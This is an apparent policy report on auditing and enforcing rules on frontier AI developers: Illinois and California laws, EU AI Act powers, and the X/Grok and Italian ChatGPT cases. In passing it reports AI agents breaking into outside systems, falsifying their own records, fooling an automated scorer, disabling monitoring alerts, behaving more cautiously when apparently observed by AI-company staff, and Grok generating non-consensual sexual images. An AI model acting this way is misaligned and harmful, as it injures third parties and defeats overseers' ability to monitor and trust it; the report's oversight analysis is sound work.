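| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

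Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Hiring the auditor early could be useful if the auditor comments on the standards while the company is writing them, but an auditor that helps write them will later be checking its own work. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Anthropic had already given METR's embedded evaluators nearly the same access as its own staff, while another signatory could have met the same promise by paying a consultancy to read its policies. Desai also worries that customers could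 mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

None of the five December promises concerns what the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result. The Accord is voluntary, so breaking them carries no penalty. If a company announced an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could in principle bring a case for deceiving consumers. If the company missed the deadline and admitted it, the likely consequences would be bad publicity and the administration's displeasure. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

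### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports, given the access and checks behind it. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, and an audit at any level could reach a favorable or unfavorable conclusion.

| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | Conclusion it can support |
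|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Time-limited examination of a system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | What a particular system was like at the time, if the company was candid |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A judgement about risk across the company as well as in one system |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken for granted | A company-wide judgement that depends much less on the company's honesty |
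| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the start of 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't yet consider the top two levels technically or organisationally feasible.

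The fourth level is so difficult because a deceptive company has many ways to mislead an auditor. It might show the auditor one model and run another, leave an internal project off its list or supply an edited log. Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve's can help expose a switched model, but they can't reveal a model the company has hidden. To find a hidden model, an auditor might compare the company's computing records with its electricity bills and chip purchases, much as a tax inspector compares declared income with spending.

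Even a candid company can give an auditor misleading evidence. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Auditors who test a model under their own names might get similarly cautious answers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models' written reasoning sometimes included a mention of recognising the user, but that newer models' reasoning does not.

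Audits also go out of date. A change to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them stops being true. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, with automated monitoring of its products and a new review after every major release or serious incident. The Illinois audit is annual, so a developer could release a new model the week after its auditor signed the report. The company would have to publish its own risk assessment for that model, but no auditor would have to examine the model for months.

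The Illinois audit doesn't fit clearly into any of the four levels. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, which suggests a scope as broad as AAL-2's. But the Act doesn't specify how many of the company's statements the auditor must verify, so a report could cover the whole company and still rely largely on unverified statements. If Illinois required auditors to state an assurance level, readers could tell how much a report relied on them.

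### The comparison with financial audit

Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting, where outsiders examine confidential records and publish an opinion that strangers rely on. Companies pay their own financial auditors, as AI developers would pay theirs. Rules make this arrangement tolerable, and Congress tightened them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that its accounts had been false.

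| | Financial audit of a US listed company | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The employer | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | The employer | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| What the auditor checks against | Detailed accounting standards | A formula for impact ratios, with no pass mark | The Act and the developer's own framework |
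| Who oversees the auditor | A dedicated national board | No dedicated body | No dedicated body |
| Penalties for a bad audit | Fines, loss of the right to audit, and lawsuits by investors | None specific to auditors | None specific to auditors |

Independent directors must appoint a company's financial auditor, set its pay and hear its complaints; the managers who prepared the accounts may not choose it. The lead audit partner must hand over to someone else after five years, and the audit firm may not sell the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping. Illinois has none of these rules for audits of AI developers, so a developer's head of safety could select the auditor who will judge the safety team.

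An experiment on pollution in India suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just within the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random, with a fixed fee from a central fund and repeat measurements to check their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than assessments of a frontier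 developer. Still, the experiment is better evidence than most of the debate about AI auditors offers, and a state could copy the scheme by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor if the accounts it certified were materially false, and the auditor then has to show that it investigated properly. The national oversight board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. An auditor may also lose its reputation. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The firm's clients had already left by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction for obstructing justice.

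This last part would be the hardest to transfer. An investor who relied on false accounts can calculate a loss from the share price. The victims of a cyberattack by an AI system probably never read the audit report, and would struggle to prove that a better audit would have prevented the attack. Heavy liability could also drive away the few organisations with the necessary skills, especially small nonprofits, which couldn't pay a large claim. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, and an oversight body, modelled on the one for accounting, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Withdrawing accreditation would punish negligence without requiring an injured person to prove a loss.

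### Bills for a federal regulator

Three proposals before the US Congress would give the government itself a larger part in the inspections. None had become law by early December 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

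- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

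If a developer needs approval to release a model, the developer bears the burden of proof, and an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market. The model could be released after the same test if the regulator had to justify blocking it.

One objection is that large companies help to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November that would place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government stop risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would spare small rivals until their revenue exceeded it.

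In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's earlier proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thinks that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks will find it harder to criticise their colleagues. Government evaluators would face the same difficulty, and some might hope for a better-paid job at the company. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before they could join one would reduce the risk, but they would lose some of the familiarity with a company's systems that makes embedded evaluators useful.

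The government would also have to find enough evaluators. Without them, a regulator might approve whatever the company sent or delay every release while it caught up.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer thinks this makes strong legislation much more likely, but a bill would normally still need President Trump's signature. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the companies signed the Accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

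## The European Commission's powers over AI models, and the cases of X and Grok

The European Union already has a regulator with many of the powers in the bills before Congress. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "providers", the companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office and has been able to punish them since 2 August 2026.

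Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is in this group by default if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The law firm WSGR notes that companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

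### From a written request to a recall

The Commission's powers over AI models come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may have its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests information.

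Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the company's answers were not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk that affects the EU. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt a risk investigation by sending the office a formal alert, in which case the office does not have to ask for documents first.

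Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "source code". The procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), are much more specific. Officials can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to inspect and change its state while it runs, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the officials' work, so that it can't learn the test questions and fix only those answers. METR's embedded evaluators had similar access to many of Anthropic's systems, but only because Anthropic invited them.

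The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but METR would have to explain its 2026 agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and most other organisations that have tested frontier models would have to explain theirs. The company under evaluation can object to an expert in writing but has no part in the choice.

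Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its basic duties under the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text sets no specific precondition for a recall, only the general one that any measure must be necessary and appropriate. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, which companies can often end by offering to change their conduct.

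The effect of a recall would depend on how the company distributes its model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off European customers within hours, but a company that has released its model's weights can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the evidence must at first sight point to a breach of the Act.

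### Which offices officials can enter

*Article 75a* lets officials enter a company's premises to investigate an AI system, which is the finished product, such as a chatbot. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the July rules let them do so to investigate a model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act from 27 July, put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform.

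| | Investigating a model | Investigating a system |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Question staff on the spot | No express power | Yes |
| Order the company to keep records | No express power | Yes |
| Daily penalties for resisting | Mentioned in passing, with no rate | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Publish the final decision | No express duty | Yes, with confidential details protected |

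Officials investigating ChatGPT as a product could therefore inspect OpenAI's office in Dublin, and call on the police if the company obstructed them. Those investigating the underlying model would have to rely on written requests and technical access. Neither group could enter the company's headquarters in San Francisco, where much of the evidence about a model's training is likely to be.

The lack of a power to order companies to preserve records could be a serious weakness. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to rely on records that agents could probably have altered before the company copied them. A regulator investigating the model involved would have to request the records quickly, with no guarantee that they still existed.

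### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover in euros, the maximum is

max(0.03 × T, 15,000,000)

At a turnover of €500 million, 3% of turnover equals €15 million. Below that level the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of revenue for smaller companies.

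| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The European maximum penalty of 3% of revenue is fifteen times what Illinois could impose for a first violation on a company just large enough to need an audit there. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

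The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer counts as a failure even if the model is safe. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four violations, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. An equal maximum is sensible because a company with something to hide would otherwise save money by refusing to cooperate.

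These are maximums, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any promises the company made under the Act's codes of practice.

### What the company can do in its defence

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can then see the Commission's file. A small number of its outside lawyers and experts may read most documents unredacted, on condition that they don't share the contents with the company, much as under a protective order in an American lawsuit. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Springlex (2024), adds the procedural protections of EU product safety law, including the right to know the exact grounds for a measure.

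The Commission generally cannot reveal business secrets, but it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and describe what it wants removed. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as public. It can also disclose a genuine secret if the need is strong enough, after giving the company notice and time to object.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. A request for information restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal could leave a company worse off.

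### The first requests

The AI Office spent the year before August talking to companies informally. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and expects to continue them. It reserves its formal powers for cases that the dialogues can't settle. Dialogue is quicker than a legal procedure if the company wants to cooperate. But the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

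The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of them hadn't published the required summary of their training data.

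Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and can fine the company if it ignores both. Article 75a makes a similar distinction for AI systems, where a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but can still be liable for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. Requiring a second request before a fine gives a company fair warning and more time, but also lets it delay.

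The Commission hardened its public position on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient.

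The Commission later asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Uuk's newsletter of 24 November also describes an open letter from three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urged the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A misleading answer can be punished only if somebody discovers that it is misleading, and a written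 request is a weak way to discover this because the company selects and describes the evidence.

### Escaped agents and the limits of the Act

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted these questions. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, and all of them were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could argue that most of what happened falls within the exemption.

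The Commission can reasonably reply that the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks from the "development" of their most capable models, as well as from their sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything inside a laboratory were exempt. But the duty applies most clearly to a model that the company has released or plans to release, so a purely internal research model is a difficult case. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, which suggests that the company thought the rules might apply, or at least didn't want to risk breaking them.

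Google then reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this as one of several incidents that led legal experts to question how far the Commission's powers reach. A court may eventually have to decide. In the meantime, a company that refuses a request because it considers a model exempt risks a fine if the court disagrees.

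### Thirty-six people and a trade dispute

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If they did nothing else, they could carry out about fourteen studies at once, each with a team the size of the one that studied research speed at Anthropic for METR. The unit therefore has enough staff to examine the leading developers closely from time to time, but not at every major release while also reading answers from dozens of companies.

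Pour Demain, a policy organisation cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but gives no figure, and it added chatbots and other systems to the office's work. Appointing outside experts would help if enough of them are independent.

Whether the Commission would use its strongest powers against an American company is partly a political question. Foreign companies must comply with the law if they offer a model in the EU, and The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, saying that a US address does not put a laboratory out of reach. But after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. If the US responded to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic with tariffs, they could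 cost European exporters more than the fine brought in.

Withdrawing a model would also hurt the European businesses that use it. A company might bet that the Commission would never do that over an incomplete answer, and it would probably be right. The threat is more credible for a model that is not yet on sale, because nobody in Europe depends on it. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the threat of fines and bans makes the Act strong enough. The Commission's dealings with X under an older law are a better guide to how such a dispute might go.

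### The €120 million fine on X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023, a few months after the duties took effect. It studied internal company documents, interviewed experts and worked with national regulators, then sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA.

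The fine consisted of €45 million for selling blue ticks in a way that misled users about who had verified an account, €35 million for a public database of advertisements that was too slow and incomplete to be useful, and €40 million for obstructing researchers. The DSA gives qualified researchers who study risks to the public a right to a platform's publicly available data. X's terms of service prohibited them from collecting this data independently, and its procedure for giving them access put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

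Researchers' access matters because they may notice harms that neither the company nor the regulator has looked for. X had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over how it collected data for reports critical of X. A US judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but few small organisations can risk being sued like this a second time.

The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would correct the blue ticks, and 90 to submit a plan for the advertisements and researchers' access. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. An appeal doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so X still had to comply unless the court ordered otherwise.

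Later that December, the US government responded by barring five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted the DSA. The US House Judiciary Committee also published the Commission's full decision in order to discredit the DSA, which gave researchers a much more detailed account of the evidence than the press release had.

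### Millions of images in eleven days

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days, and estimated that about 3 million of them were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

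The estimate for children was based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total, and mistakes in judging people's ages could widen that range. Outsiders could measure the problem because Grok had posted its answers publicly, but they would not have had access to images that people made privately.

On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the DSA to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before introducing Grok's features in the EU, and whether it had sent the Commission the required risk report. The records could show what X knew before the launch, which the images could not.

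X changed the product before any regulator reached a decision. On 9 January it limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Within a week it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, in many cases telling it that the subjects did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The tests showed that X's changes were inadequate, but Reuters could not determine the reason from black-box testing alone.

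The DSA sets no deadline for finishing proceedings. The earlier case took almost two years from its opening to the fine. At the same pace, a case that began in January 2026 would last until January 2028.

The Digital Omnibus has since added a ban, in force from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company violates the ban if it offers a system made for that purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards. Repeated tests like those by Reuters would be direct evidence of the second kind of violation. The AI Office would handle such a case against Grok, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot and because Grok is part of X. It could use its inspection powers, and the maximum fine would be €35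 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

### The search in Paris

In January 2025, a year before the Grok scandal, French prosecutors opened an inquiry into complaints that X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. They asked for the algorithm and for data on users' posts, and in July X publicly refused, calling the investigation politically motivated. Prosecutors later widened the inquiry to include Grok posts denying the Holocaust, and then the sexual images.

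On 3 February 2026, police searched X's offices in Paris with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The suspected offences included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. A search prevents a company from choosing which documents in the building investigators see, but a local office is unlikely to hold a platform's source code or records of the discussions that led to Grok's release. X denied wrongdoing and called the search a politically motivated abuse of the law.

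Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation. Two days before the interview date, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help the French investigators, arguing that their case interfered with free speech. A criminal inquiry can target individuals as well as companies, and France could in principle try someone in their absence, but it can't easily obtain records or testimony in the United States without American cooperation.

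### Ofcom's half of the problem

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, acted faster than the other two. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave the company four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Ofcom can demand information and fine companies that don't comply. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's safety duties is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it.

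Ofcom could investigate whether X had protected its users from illegal images, but in February it said it couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app created them. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material with each other. A chatbot that only answers its own user may not be any of these. Ofcom could therefore have powers over an image that Grok posted on X but not over the same image made in the app.

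Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, partly filled the gap on 3 February by opening its own investigation of X and xAI. It asked whether they had used people's personal data lawfully to make the images, which applies equally to the app. The government also promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom said its investigation could take months and would continue despite the changes X had made. This was sensible, because the company could reverse a voluntary change once the publicity had passed.

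### Italy's fine on OpenAI

A regulator's decision can also be overturned on appeal. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 after a fault exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, the same amount as the fixed maximum in the AI Act. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told users too little, failed to report the breach to the authority and lacked a proper way to check users' ages. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

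OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, three years after the investigation began.

The Garante had achieved more in the first month. On 30 March 2023 it issued an emergency order against OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after publishing more about how it trained its models, giving people a form to object to the use of their data, and adding an age check for Italian users. The court's ruling came too late to affect any of this. The Commission could achieve a similar effect with its power to order interim measures under the AI Act, but it would have to show an urgent risk of serious damage, and few disputes over a missing document would meet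 that condition.

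## California's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI, and the federal inquiry

California, OpenAI's home state, passed the first US law on frontier AI developers in 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta still investigated, and in November he sued the company under much older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices.

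### What SB 53 requires

The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Like the Illinois Act, it covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
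- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

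Employees whose job is to assess or manage these dangers can report them to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures. But the state can't check incidents it never hears about, and the paper lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.

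### Why the hack fell below the threshold

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm to people or property.

| Kind of incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported injuries, and the agents' target was another company's systems |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real: a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on this scale |
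| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Open to argument |

A developer that loses control of hundreds of agents for days therefore doesn't have to report it if nobody is hurt and the fourth category doesn't apply.

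There is a reasonable case that it did apply, as the state contends, though the text doesn't compel that reading. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified some of their own records, and that most of those in the attack aimed to fool the automated scorer. ExploitGym tested whether models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not cover what the agents did. But the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious, and a scorer is not clearly a form of "monitoring".

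A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed an incident report about this, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

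Even if the hack was not reportable, other parts of SB 53 may apply. A large developer's framework must cover risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If OpenAI broke its own framework, Bonta could seek a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request and this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had risen, but it would have had a much harder time explaining why it owed the state no report. A simpler amendment would require developers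 to report every time a model enters somebody else's computer systems without permission.

### How an investigative subpoena works

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and made the subpoena public the next day, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the office wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations that its agents had got past their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected them.

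This kind of subpoena comes before any lawsuit. California law lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and testimony to find out whether a company has broken the law, without first showing that it probably has. Investigators must generally keep what they receive confidential, though they can use it in court.

The subpoena that Alabama sent OpenAI in August shows in detail what such a demand can contain. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices and makes 16 demands. Among other things, OpenAI had to:

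- name every employee involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it
- hand over everything about how and when the company became aware of the intrusion
- describe the safety measures for the test and provide the documents behind them
- name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and provide the related documents
- provide all documents about other cases in which its models had entered systems without authorisation

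These demands covered much that the outside investigators at OpenAI could not examine, including why staff had let the June test run continue. An employee's written warning could be especially useful because it would show what the company knew before the attack.

The instructions also make it harder to leave evidence out. OpenAI had to preserve relevant records, supply drafts as well as final versions, and explain when and why it had destroyed any document. If it withheld material as legally privileged, it had to name the author and recipients and give the reason. Whoever compiled the answers had to sign an affidavit. The subpoena defines the intrusion using web pages as they appeared on specific dates, so OpenAI couldn't narrow the inquiry by editing its blog post.

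Some of the demands are very broad. Alabama asked for "all Documents" relating to the intrusion and defined "relating to" as relevant in any way. Companies usually negotiate such demands, for example by offering to search certain employees' files from an agreed period.

If the two sides can't agree, the company can refuse and object in court. In California, the attorney general then asks a judge to order compliance. The judge considers whether the state has authority to conduct the inquiry, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The company may also argue that the search would be too burdensome or that documents are privileged. These tests favour the state, but an argument over scope can take months. If the company loses and still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt.

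### What OpenAI handed over

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. The state says OpenAI also refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

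If this is accurate, officials who could legally demand evidence had received far less by mid-November than investigators from METR and Redwood, who had no such power. OpenAI gave those investigators more than a thousand transcripts, but on terms it had agreed to in advance. A prosecutor could use the same material to seek penalties, so OpenAI's lawyers had a strong reason to release it slowly.

Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena. The lawsuit lets the state use discovery, and a judge can punish OpenAI if it withholds evidence. It also lets OpenAI demand evidence from the state and question the state's witnesses under oath.

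### The claims against OpenAI

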